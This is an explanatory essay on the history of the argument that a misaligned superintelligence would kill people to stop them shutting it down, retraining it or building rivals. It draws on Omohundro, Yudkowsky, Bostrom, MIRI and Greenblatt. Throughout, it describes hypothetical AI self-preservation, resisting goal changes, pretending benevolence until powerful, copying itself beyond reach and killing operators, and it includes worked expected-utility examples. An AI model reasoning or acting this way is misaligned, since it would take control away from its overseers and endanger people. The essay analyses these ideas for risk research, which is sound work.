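# History of the argument that an AI would kill humanity to prevent interference

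## What does the interference argument claim?

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence expect that an AI much more capable than humans could kill most or all of humanity. The interference argument is one of several reasons they give. According to this argument, a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would kill people to stop them from interfering by switching it off, altering it, or building a rival AI.

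The interference argument starts with an AI that pursues a goal over years or decades, where the goal is not quite the one its builders intended. When the builders notice, they will try to correct the AI or turn it off, and either would end its pursuit of that goal. The AI can foresee this. According to the argument, it will kill everyone who might interfere if it has the means, if killing them protects its goal more reliably than bargaining with them or guarding them, and if it gives their lives little or no weight. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate or fear people.

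Laid out in steps, it makes five claims:

1. The AI has goals that reach into the future.
2. Living people could obstruct those goals.
3. Killing people would remove the threat at an acceptable cost and risk to the AI.
4. No cheaper way of removing the threat is good enough.
5. The AI values human lives too little to pay for the alternative.

### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, gives the case of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon, and whose instrumental goals include new trainers and longer practice runs. (She writes "terminal" for "final", as many authors do.)

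Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because those goals serve almost any final goal. A runner, a novelist and a burglar, for example, all do better with money and all need to stay alive. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini list self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources among the usual candidates. They also warn that some candidates may fail even if others hold. For instance, an AI that could not control the goals of its improved successor might have good reason not to improve itself. The interference argument relies on self-preservation and on the wish to keep one's goals unaltered, so it could still hold if the other candidates were refuted.

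The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has spent two decades working on how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and it now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which AI Frontiers condensed in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

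A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025, defines it slightly more strictly, as an AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Neither definition implies consciousness. In MIRI's usage, an AI has a goal if it keeps acting on the world to bring about one particular long-run result, whether or not it has feelings.

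An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or users intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen when developers train a system by rewarding it. First, the developers may reward the wrong thing. One team gave a boat-racing program points, hoping it would learn to win races, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Another team trained a program to gather apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and it kept doing so in places where no monster could appear.

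Takeover means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases in which AIs pay for the power and largely keep their side of the deal. Superintelligence is one route to takeover. Bales and colleagues add that a very large number of cooperating copies could take over, or that people could hand over control because the AI does useful work for them. An AI is secure when humans no longer have any practical means of threatening it.

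Extinction means that every human dies, while mass death means that a large share die and some survive. Authors in this field often write "kill us" for both. Greenblatt gives an unusually exact definition of extinction, which requires that every human in the universe be dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts a person as dead if an AI has remade them, without consent, into someone extremely different.

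### How much each step has to carry

Step 1 requires only that future events, such as next year's, affect whether the AI achieves its goal. An AI that answers one question and has no goals concerning anything afterwards loses nothing when someone turns it off, so the argument does not apply to it. MIRI doubts that such AIs will remain typical, because it thinks solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that drops a plan when an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. Bales and colleagues report that Eric Drexler, by contrast, has argued that engineers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this sort.

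Given such a goal, step 2 follows fairly easily. MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. A change of goals is also an obstacle, because an AI that pursues goal A can predict that the world will contain less of A if its makers rewrite it to pursue goal B. Shutdown is the simplest case. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist its owner's attempts to turn it off. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist interference, but it does need to be good at working out what its goal requires.

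Steps 1 and 2 establish only a reason to prevent interference. A prisoner who wants to escape has a reason to get past the guards, but bribing them or waiting for the shift to change would work as well as murder. Bales and colleagues stop at this point when they write that AIs might seek to *disempower* humans in order to limit interference, since disempowered people can still be alive. The last three steps turn the motive for control into a motive for killing, and they are more open to dispute than the first two.

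Step 3 concerns what the AI would lose or risk by killing humanity. An attempt might fail and provoke a response, or succeed and leave the AI without the people who run its power stations. Superior strength alone does not make the killing worthwhile. *The Problem* passes over this point quickly, but *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from it, arguing that misalignment and a vast gap in strength "are not enough to guarantee catastrophe". The paper first considers a world where humans can impose credible sanctions on the AI, which might satisfy steps 1, 2 and 5 completely and still leave people alone. It then weakens the humans' position by degrees. In the second case, the AI is too powerful to punish but still has to compete with other AIs for what humans produce. In the third, it has no rivals. In the last and bleakest, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's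 future.

Step 4 requires comparing killing with everything else the AI could do about the threat, such as hiding copies of itself, winning its operators' trust, paying people off, confiscating their computers, or watching them. "Cheaper" here has to cover time and leftover risk as well as materials, since a precaution that uses no resources but fails once in ten years may be a poor choice for an agent that plans in centuries. Killing's one clear advantage is that it is permanent. MIRI relies on this in *The Problem* when it argues that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals, and never worry about them again, would probably take it. *The Problem* offers almost no other support for step 4, and its argument depends heavily on the word "easy", although a superintelligence may find the alternatives easy as well.

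Step 5 does not follow from misalignment. An AI could have goals bad enough to make it seize power and still care somewhat whether people live, a possibility that Greenblatt takes seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount, which is one of the central points of *Resources for Chapter 5* in the online supplement to their book. Another page there, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, says that sparing humanity would not take many of a superintelligence's resources, but that the AI would still need some reason to give them up.

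### Four reasons for one AI to kill

An AI might also have reasons to kill humanity other than removing threats. Suppose a mining company trains an AI to find patterns in geological surveys. The AI becomes superintelligent, and training leaves it with a final goal nobody intended, which is to find as many prime numbers as it can. There is no largest prime, so it will always have a use for more computers.

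In the shutdown version of the interference argument, the company's engineers discover what the AI has been doing at night and schedule a retraining for Monday. The retraining will make the AI look for ore and stop searching for primes. So the AI kills the engineers and anyone else who could order a retraining.

In the rival version, the AI has copied itself beyond the engineers' reach, and nobody can retrain it. But a laboratory in another country is a year from completing a second superintelligence, which would put the world's computers to some other use. People themselves pose little threat to the AI, but it kills them because they can build a rival superintelligence, the only serious threat to it.

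The resource argument does not require humans to pose a threat to the AI. Computers need matter and energy, and the living world, including human bodies, contains both. MIRI repeats a well-known slogan: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". According to the book's supplement, richer deposits elsewhere would not protect anyone, because an AI can take the resources of both the Earth and the asteroids.

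In the side-effect argument, the AI covers the continents with computing centres, and their waste heat makes the planet too hot to live on. The AI's plan does not involve people, even as material. MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable in this way within a few months.

| Reason | What people are to the AI | What would remove the reason | Who would have to die |
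|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown version | Operators who can stop or alter it | Copies of the AI beyond anyone's reach | Those who can get at the controls, or could regain them |
| Rival version | Builders of another superintelligence | A reliable way to stop new AI projects | Those who could restart an AI industry |
| Resource argument | Matter and energy | A harvest that costs more than it yields | Everyone worth harvesting |
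| Side-effect argument | Bystanders | Shelters, or slower industry | Everyone who depends on the open environment |

The last column helps distinguish extinction from mass death. A few thousand people on a remote island with no electricity cannot shut down a superintelligence or build another, so the interference argument gives an AI almost no reason to kill them, unless their descendants might become a threat. The heat would kill them anyway. Taken alone, both versions of the interference argument support a prediction of mass death better than one of extinction.

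Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks disputes about AI risk into chains of reasoning, groups 14 chains from 12 speakers under the heading that misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. In the summary chain, the AI develops subgoals "such as self-preservation and resource acquisition" and then competes against, overrides or displaces humanity. It is unclear which of the two subgoals leads the AI to kill people. The difference matters because an experiment in which an AI resists shutdown is evidence about steps 1 and 2, but not about whether an AI would want to use people's atoms.

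Greenblatt sorts the causes differently. His first is killing that helps an AI win or keep power, which covers both versions of the interference argument. His second, industrial expansion, combines resources and side effects. His third is not among the four reasons above. Training might happen to leave an AI with preferences about humans that make it want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing. The killing would then serve a final goal. He considers this unlikely but not negligible.

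### Weak AIs and secure ones

Which of the five steps is hardest to establish depends on how strong the AI is. In its first month, the prime-hunting AI has no factories of its own. It runs on the company's machines, and people generate its electricity and replace its failed chips. If it killed them, the search for primes would end within days. An article in The Spectator on Yudkowsky and Soares's book observes that an AI that has to trick or frighten people into helping it is vulnerable, because people could still turn it off. At this stage, step 3 is the hardest to establish, because killing people would do the AI too much harm and carry too much risk.

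Step 4, by contrast, is fairly easy to accept for a weak AI. It cannot watch eight billion people or confiscate their computers, and it cannot be sure they would keep a bargain. If it could manage without human labour, killing a great many people might be its best chance of winning. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a higher fraction of humanity in a takeover, because they would find it harder to be confident of success without doing so. But he also mentions that an AI may need human allies for a while.

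Ten years later, the same AI is secure, with its own power stations, robots and chip factories, and copies of itself in places no human can reach. Step 3 is now easy for it. Step 2 is now only a forecast, since people pose no threat today and the most they could do is build a rival some day. The AI could also guard against that in ways a weak AI can't. For example, it could take away every advanced chip and station machines at the few sites where anyone might make more. The argument now has to show that killing everyone is better for the AI than such measures, as step 4 asserts. MIRI's argument that AI would cause human extinction does not depend on this claim. *The Problem* allows that an AI may be "too powerful to view humans as threats" and predicts that it would wipe them out anyway, as a side effect of its industry.

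As an AI becomes more powerful, step 3 therefore becomes easier to satisfy and step 4 harder. The interference argument is strongest when an AI could survive without humans but could not yet be sure of surviving if they opposed it.

How large an advantage killing must have depends on step 5. If the AI gives human lives no weight, the smallest advantage is enough, and even a secure AI with easy precautions available might kill people to avoid the bother of maintaining them. If it gives them a little weight, the advantage must be large enough to outweigh them. Greenblatt argues in his notes that an extremely small motive to keep people alive could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, since an AI with effectively all power would give up so little by sparing them. He does not expect so small a motive to prevent much of the killing that helps an AI win power, because sparing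 people at that stage might make it lose.

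## How did resisting shutdown become a reason to kill?

People worried about the off switch long before anyone explained why a machine would defend itself against it. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing remarked that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in *Science* that if a machine acts too fast for its operators to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The AI researcher Stuart Russell later took up Wiener's problem in *Scientific American*. Neither Turing's remark nor Wiener's warning involves a machine that attacks people because they might intervene.

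Films connected resisting shutdown with killing. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 reads the lips of two astronauts who are planning to disconnect it. It kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other back into the ship, explaining that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the operators of Skynet, an American military network, try to shut it down when it becomes self-aware, and Skynet responds by starting a nuclear war. *Sci-Fi AI*, an essay from Florida A&M University, describes the general plot, in which a military AI sees its makers as a potential threat and strikes first. Skynet kills on the scale that the interference argument predicts, but the film gives it little motive beyond self-awareness.

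### A goal instead of an instinct

A survival instinct is an inborn disposition to avoid death. Animals have it because those without it left fewer young, and it makes them flee or fight without working out what their death would prevent. Software did not evolve this way. Inverse reported that Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, told an audience at New York University that AIs would not care about being switched off, because they lack this instinct. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* makes a similar argument from evolution, that there is no reason to expect self-preservation in AIs unless people breed them under blind selection.

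Steve Omohundro's argument avoids both objections because it does not start from fear of death. Omohundro is a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that improves itself. He also sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, told about a thousand people in San Francisco that virtually any rational agent would work hard to preserve itself, "even if that is not directly built in to it", because a system that no longer runs cannot pursue its goal. *The Off-Switch Game*, a later analysis of when a robot would let a person turn it off, also distinguishes an instinct for self-preservation from self-preservation that results from having an objective.

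### Why the off switch scores badly

Omohundro borrowed his model of a rational agent from economics. The agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and it has a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. To evaluate an action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the results:

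EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, and EU is expected utility. The agent takes whichever action has the highest EU, and the formula has no term for survival.

Omohundro argues that an AI would behave this way even if nobody designed it to. His argument starts with what he calls vulnerabilities. A system has one if its preferences or beliefs make it use up space, time, matter or energy without getting anything it values in return. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles until her petrol runs out. Similarly, someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. According to theorems that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, an agent without such vulnerabilities acts as if it were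 maximising expected utility.

Evolution removes only the weaknesses that life happens to expose. Omohundro gave his audience the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a competitor and came back every day for a month to fight it. A self-improving AI, however, could search its own design for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited and repair them. He therefore expected self-improvement to push every kind of AI, from neural networks to theorem provers, towards the rational agent described in economics textbooks.

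Suppose such an agent is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. To use invented numbers, it wins ten games a day and would win 36,500 if left running for ten years. If a roboticist tries to unplug the robot and it lets her, it wins no more games. If it resists with a reasonable chance of success, it wins more games on average. The robot therefore resists, for the same reason that it would avoid a flat battery.

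The robot would also resist engineers who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Some changes of goal would be worse for an agent than shutdown. In the 2008 paper, Omohundro imagines an arsonist rewriting the utility function of a book-loving agent so that it loves burning books. The agent would then destroy books instead of just no longer collecting them, which he says may be a fate much worse than death.

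Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, objects to Omohundro's chess example on the grounds that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the space of moves it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, in which no board position represents someone unplugging the machine. Omohundro, however, was describing a system that can model how its actions affect the world. The objection shows that his example was misleading and that his 2007 claim that the discussion "applies to all AIs" was too broad, but it does not apply to an AI that knows it runs on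 a machine people can turn off.

### From "resist" to "killer"

Omohundro initially described self-preservation as mostly defensive. In his 2007 account, an AI would copy its utility function and lock the copies in safe places, or scramble its energy supplies so that a thief could not use them. He attributed most of the frightening scenarios to the drive to acquire resources. He said an agent would do "almost anything it can" to avoid dying, which could include killing, though he did not mention killing. A summary of the accompanying paper warned that the worst traits of such systems "could bring widespread destruction", without specifying which drive would cause it.

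Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), his best-known paper on the subject, that November and published it in February 2008. In it, he wrote that the chess robot "will resist being turned off". He went slightly further in a ten-minute talk in Memphis on 3 March 2008, which he transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), telling his listeners that if they tried to unplug the robot, "it will try to stop you!" He also said in the talk that a system would not particularly care whom it hurt, but he was describing how it would gather resources, not how it would respond to shutdown.

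In a 2012 book chapter, Omohundro described a robot that blocks a person's attempts to unplug it. If the person persists, the robot eventually develops the subgoal of stopping that person permanently. Omohundro does not say how, and permanently locking the person out of the laboratory might be enough.

Omohundro made the explicit claim about killing in February 2013, when he posted the preprint of a journal article and a long excerpt from it. In the excerpt, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he repeats the reasoning about the plug and the persistent roboticist. He then says that the robot "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection", because its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, in 2014.

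In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro returned to the milder claim that a chess robot should try to stay on because it cannot play when it is off. This is much easier to defend than the claim about the killer, because it leaves open what the robot would do to stay on.

The passage about killing adds two conditions to the earlier argument: the roboticist will keep trying, and nothing in the robot's goal counts against killing. In the invented example, the robot can guard its plug successfully 99 times in 100. If the roboticist gives up after one failure, guarding yields about 36,100 wins on average. If she tries again every morning, the robot lasts about a hundred days on average, and guarding yields about 990 wins. If the robot instead tries to kill her, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and she unplugs it if it fails, the attempt yields 32,850 wins on average, since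 nothing is deducted for her death. That is less than guarding yields if she gives up, but far more than it yields if she keeps trying.

That calculation includes no penalty for her death. If the designers had subtracted 50,000 wins for any attempt to kill, the attempt would score minus 17,150, and the robot would do better to let her pull the plug.

### One roboticist is not humanity

Omohundro's robot kills one person who keeps trying to unplug it. In the interference argument, an AI kills almost everyone, including the many people who never tried to unplug it. Omohundro does not extend his reasoning that far in the passage about the killing.

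The step is difficult because other people react. Suppose that after the robot kills the roboticist, the police manage to disconnect it 99 times in 100. Killing her is then worth only about 330 wins, a third of what the robot would get by guarding the plug every morning. To prefer killing everyone, the robot would have to expect that it could defeat all the people who might respond, that it could keep running without them, and that it would do worse by leaving them alive. The first two conditions belong to step 3 of the interference argument and the last to step 4. Omohundro needed only one robot and one roboticist because he was answering engineers who believed they could always pull the plug.

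Even in the case of the single roboticist, the missing penalty for murder shows only that the robot's goal does not rule out killing, not that killing is the best option. If the robot had a 95 per cent chance of successfully copying itself to a distant computer, and its goal counted the copy's wins, copying would be worth an expected 34,675 wins, more than killing. Whether the copy's wins count depends on how the designers wrote the goal.

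Omohundro's papers contain many such alternatives. He expected systems to disperse copies of themselves, which makes the loss of any one copy less serious. He thought a weak system could scramble its energy so that a stronger one would gain more by trading than by conquest. He credited Carl Shulman, then a young researcher, with the idea that an agent might give itself a taste for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. The 2013 excerpt describes systems that would accept changes to their goals to escape something worse, such as a criminal AI that agrees to "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison. In a 2010 reply, which EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists alongside Omohundro's papers, Shulman examined when such bargains would fail.

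Omohundro came closer to describing a danger to everyone when he wrote about resources and competitors. In the 2012 chapter, he predicted that uncontrolled systems would try to control all available resources and destroy any competing systems. This resembles the rival version of the interference argument, except that the targets are the competing systems rather than the people who could build more of them. In the 2013 excerpt, he mentioned murder a second time, as one way to take others' resources. His work contains early forms of both the interference argument and the resource argument, and Nick Bostrom drew on both when he restated the drives.

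### What the robot's goal left out

Omohundro blamed the robot's behaviour on its narrow goal. A human chess enthusiast also cares about friends, strangers and staying out of prison, but the robot's only goal is chess. He compared it to a human sociopath fixated on the game. The press release for the 2014 article quotes his claim that most simple utility functions "will cause harmful behaviour".

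Omohundro explained in the 2012 chapter why he expected adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour to fail. Suppose the robot robs people at cash machines to pay for chess books, and its designers make it feel revulsion within ten feet of a cash machine. It still wants money, so it robs people from just over ten feet away. If the designers forbid taking things by force, it may hire someone else to do it. The penalty of 50,000 wins for killing has the same weakness. A robot with that penalty would not kill the roboticist itself, but it might lock her in a cellar or pay someone to get rid of her.

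He therefore wanted designers to give AIs broader goals that include cooperation with others, and wanted laws and enforcement to back those goals up. He cited estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population and more than half of the people convicted of serious crimes, and argued that laws usually keep them from causing harm. Enforcement depends on step 3, because it works only if someone is strong enough to punish the offender. Omohundro acknowledged this difficulty in the 2012 chapter, writing that once AIs are more powerful than people, people will need other AIs to enforce the laws.

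For the period before that, he proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Builders of stone arches used to put up a wooden frame first, because an arch cannot support itself until it is complete. Similarly, engineers would first build deliberately limited AIs, such as ones that run only on particular hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed supply of energy. They would prove mathematically that a system stays within those limits, up to some small probability of failure, and then use it to help design a more powerful successor. The preprint page for *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) describes this as a way to have high confidence in safety at each stage of development.

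A proof of this kind covers the engineers' model of the hardware, and the real machine may differ from the model. Omohundro pointed out that an AI whose goals conflict with its limits would look for those differences. He thought it was much better to build systems that want to stay within their limits, with a built-in fallback such as turning themselves off whenever something unexpected happens. An AI with that fallback would not resist shutdown when shutdown matters most, provided it kept the fallback when it improved itself.

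In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving AIs goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, although simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

### How people responded

Omohundro had expected people to agree that there was a problem and start working on safe designs. According to his 2016 post, some audience members instead stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that his view of intelligence was not "feminine" enough, or that the argument applied only to systems that had evolved, or only to ones built on logic or emotion. He also mentions hundreds of vitriolic forum posts and says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea. This is Omohundro's own account, and it leaves out the better objections.

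The press noticed the argument in April 2014, when the journal article appeared online. Taylor & Francis, the journal's publisher, issued a press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which compared the article to the plot of *The Terminator*. It opened with a joke that a computer might be a very sore loser, but Omohundro's robot has no feelings about losing and resists being unplugged because that would stop it from playing. The news site Phys.org reprinted the release on 17 April under a calmer title, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014).

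The fullest news story was *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* (Tucker, 2014), which the military news site Defense One published in the month the film *Transcendence* opened. Tucker explained utility functions, quoted the passage about permanently stopping the roboticist, and concluded from it that the more logical a robot is, the more likely it is "to fight you to the death". He also told readers that a robot uprising was likely. His headline went further than the passage he quoted, because an uprising involves many machines fighting people in general. He reported the scaffolding proposal too, and worried that the US military was moving in the opposite direction by giving autonomous weapons more responsibility.

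Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took the danger seriously, examined Omohundro's 2008 paper as one of several famous predictions about AI in *AI prediction case study 5*. They had submitted the work to the proceedings of a December 2012 conference in Oxford where Omohundro gave a keynote, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. They split his thesis into two claims. They judged the weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design *could* develop the drives, almost certainly true, because each step makes the AI better at achieving the goal it already has. They found that the strong claim, that such an AI very probably *would* develop them, rests on assumptions Omohundro had not defended.

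One assumption is that an AI would come to maximise expected utility. Armstrong and his colleagues pointed out that a system can be exploitable in theory and still lose very little in practice. Humans fall for extended warranties, but they do not usually lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI that is not yet a strict maximiser might even regard becoming one as dangerous, because a maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function omits, and the AI might be unsure that the function included everything it valued. The pressure to become one would be strongest where competitors were ready to exploit any weakness.

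They also used humans as a test case. If nearly every intelligent agent developed the drives, people should too, yet many people turn down powerful careers or avoid improving their reasoning. A commenter on the post replied that this fits the theory, because someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is giving up a means to get something she wants for its own sake. The reply is right about instrumental goals, but the prediction of dangerous behaviour is still in doubt. If agents often want other things more than power or safety, an AI might too.

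The argument that an AI would kill to avoid shutdown depends most on how strong its drives are, because an AI might want to stay switched on but not enough to take lives. Armstrong and his colleagues wrote that, for the danger to follow, a realistic AI would have to be willing to sacrifice anything else to its goals. They considered this unproven, but plausible if the AI's goals were much simpler than human morality.

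They gave the argument some credit because its critics had repeatedly proposed easy solutions that turned out to have flaws. This is modest evidence, since the argument's defenders found most of the flaws, and a bad objection to a claim does not make the claim true. They also suggested reading Omohundro as describing a simplified agent, in the way that supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. On this reading, the chess robot is a baseline, and a designer who says that a particular AI would not kill to stay switched on should be able to explain how it differs from the robot.

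## Would an AI kill people as threats or as raw material?

Omohundro's papers gave two reasons why an AI would kill people: they might switch it off, and they hold resources it could use. Between 2001 and 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and their colleagues developed the point about resources much further. They based their general case for expecting human extinction on it, and mentioned the threat from people mainly when describing how a takeover might unfold.

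### An AI that does not hit back

Yudkowsky wrote about self-defence in machines six years before Omohundro's talk in San Francisco. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length document published by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), he tried to work out how to design an AI that helps people and does not harm them. He argued that people go wrong about AI by attributing human instincts to it, and his main example was the instinct to hit back.

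A person who is punched in the nose feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to notice only that a fist had bumped into its nose, and perhaps to stand somewhere else next time. A more experienced AI would work out that the attacker meant to do damage. It could then try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision, or remove the motive behind it, perhaps just by asking the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would be a strange idea to such an AI, because hurting a person achieves nothing in itself. It becomes useful only if the AI knows that people attack less often when they expect a blow in return. Even then, Yudkowsky thought hitting back would usually do the AI more harm than good, because onlookers would want to destroy it.

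Yudkowsky concluded that retaliation, for an AI, is "just another subgoal". Omohundro later agreed that self-defence needs no instinct, but he stressed that an AI would defend itself anyway. Yudkowsky stressed that it would do so only where this served some further goal, and he doubted that a young AI would even think of itself as something to protect. He imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. If someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte, the AI detects that its traffic modelling has got worse but has no obvious way of telling that the person was attacking it. It also welcomes the programmers who rewrite it, because they make it better at managing traffic. (Omohundro's book-loving agent objects to a different kind of change, a rewrite of its goals.) In a footnote, Yudkowsky warned that a badly designed traffic AI might start running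 over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because they were in the way and nobody had taught it that this was bad.

Yudkowsky also described how people's ability to hurt an AI could keep them safe. An AI that lives among people who can hurt it, or who have something it wants, benefits from staying on good terms with them. He thought this held whatever the AI's goal, even exterminating humanity, and called it a "convergent subgoal" eleven years before Bostrom made convergence a named thesis. He expected the motive to last only until AIs were physically able to try to wipe people out. People's power to interfere therefore gives a weak AI a reason to behave well, and becomes a reason to kill them only when the AI has a good chance of winning.

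The resource argument appears in passing in the same document. Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who objects that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole Solar System into computing machinery and exterminate humanity along the way. He replies that everyone who hears the example, including the sceptic, recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and that designers might be able to build an AI that fully understands how people make that judgement. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI uses a similar example, in which a superintelligence turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories for making paperclips.

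### The sentence about atoms

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, gave the resource argument its best-known wording. He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. He had a draft by 31 August 2006, about a year before Omohundro's talk, so the sentence probably owes nothing to Omohundro's theory of drives. Oxford University Press published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

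Just before this, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He thinks it could then rebuild the Solar System "unopposed" and would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It would rearrange the matter around it to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless that goal specifically took account of what happened to people. The sentence about atoms therefore describes an AI that humans can no longer threaten, so the interference argument does not apply to it, at least until people can build a rival.

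Taken literally, the claim that an AI would kill people for their atoms is not very persuasive. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and an AI that wanted only atoms could easily do without them. The argument is much stronger if the AI wants the land, sunlight and air that people need.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) put the argument in this stronger form in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismissed a robot rebellion as science fiction and said the more plausible danger is that AIs could take the scarce resources humans need to survive. For example, AIs might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy and find better uses for it than supporting human life. The paper cited Omohundro for this but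 did not mention his example of a robot that resists being unplugged.

They mentioned the danger that people pose to an AI only once. An unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, they wrote, because it could not work towards its goals if someone destroyed it. In their account, the AI deceives people to avoid being shut down, but it kills them by taking resources. The Singularity Institute's wish to keep its distance from films may partly explain this emphasis, since an AI that kills to protect itself sounds more like Skynet than one that takes everybody's sunlight.

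### Goals that outlive the machine

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these scattered arguments into two general theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become wise and kind on its own.

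The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom claimed only for many intelligent agents, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. He remarked that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have a good instrumental reason to.

The thesis predicts what an agent will want, but not how it will get it. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may find ways of pursuing an instrumental goal that do not readily occur to us. So even if every superintelligence protects itself, it does not follow that it will do so by killing people. Step 4 of the interference argument requires comparing killing with other precautions, and the paper does not make that comparison.

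Bostrom also states the case for self-preservation more cautiously than Omohundro does. He expects many agents to care about their own survival "to some degree", even if they don't value it for its own sake. But a program can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of any particular copy may not matter much to it.

He thought that preserving an agent's final goals, which he called goal-content integrity, was in a sense more fundamental than survival. Suppose that an AI is calculating pi on a thousand machines. Unplugging one machine would reduce its capacity by a thousandth, while an update that made all thousand forecast the weather instead would end the calculation, even though every copy kept running. An engineer who can write that update is therefore a much greater threat to the AI's goal than a caretaker who can unplug a machine.

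This changes what the shutdown version of the interference argument has to show. Omohundro's chess robot could be safe only if it controlled its own plug, but software with many copies can keep running after many of them are shut down. The danger to it comes from people who could alter or delete every copy, and there may be few of them. Bostrom also listed cases in which an agent would willingly change its own goals. It might adopt a goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect the change, so that they would trust it to honour a deal. Or it might delete a rarely used part of its goals to save storage space.

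### Certain resources and possible threats

Bostrom placed fewer limits on the goal of acquiring resources. He argued that with mature technology almost any goal can make use of matter and energy, and that collecting them would become very easy. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself from materials found on the way, one successful launch would be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about one small volume of space could use resources from outside it to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on collecting resources so that it could keep checking that it had made 32.

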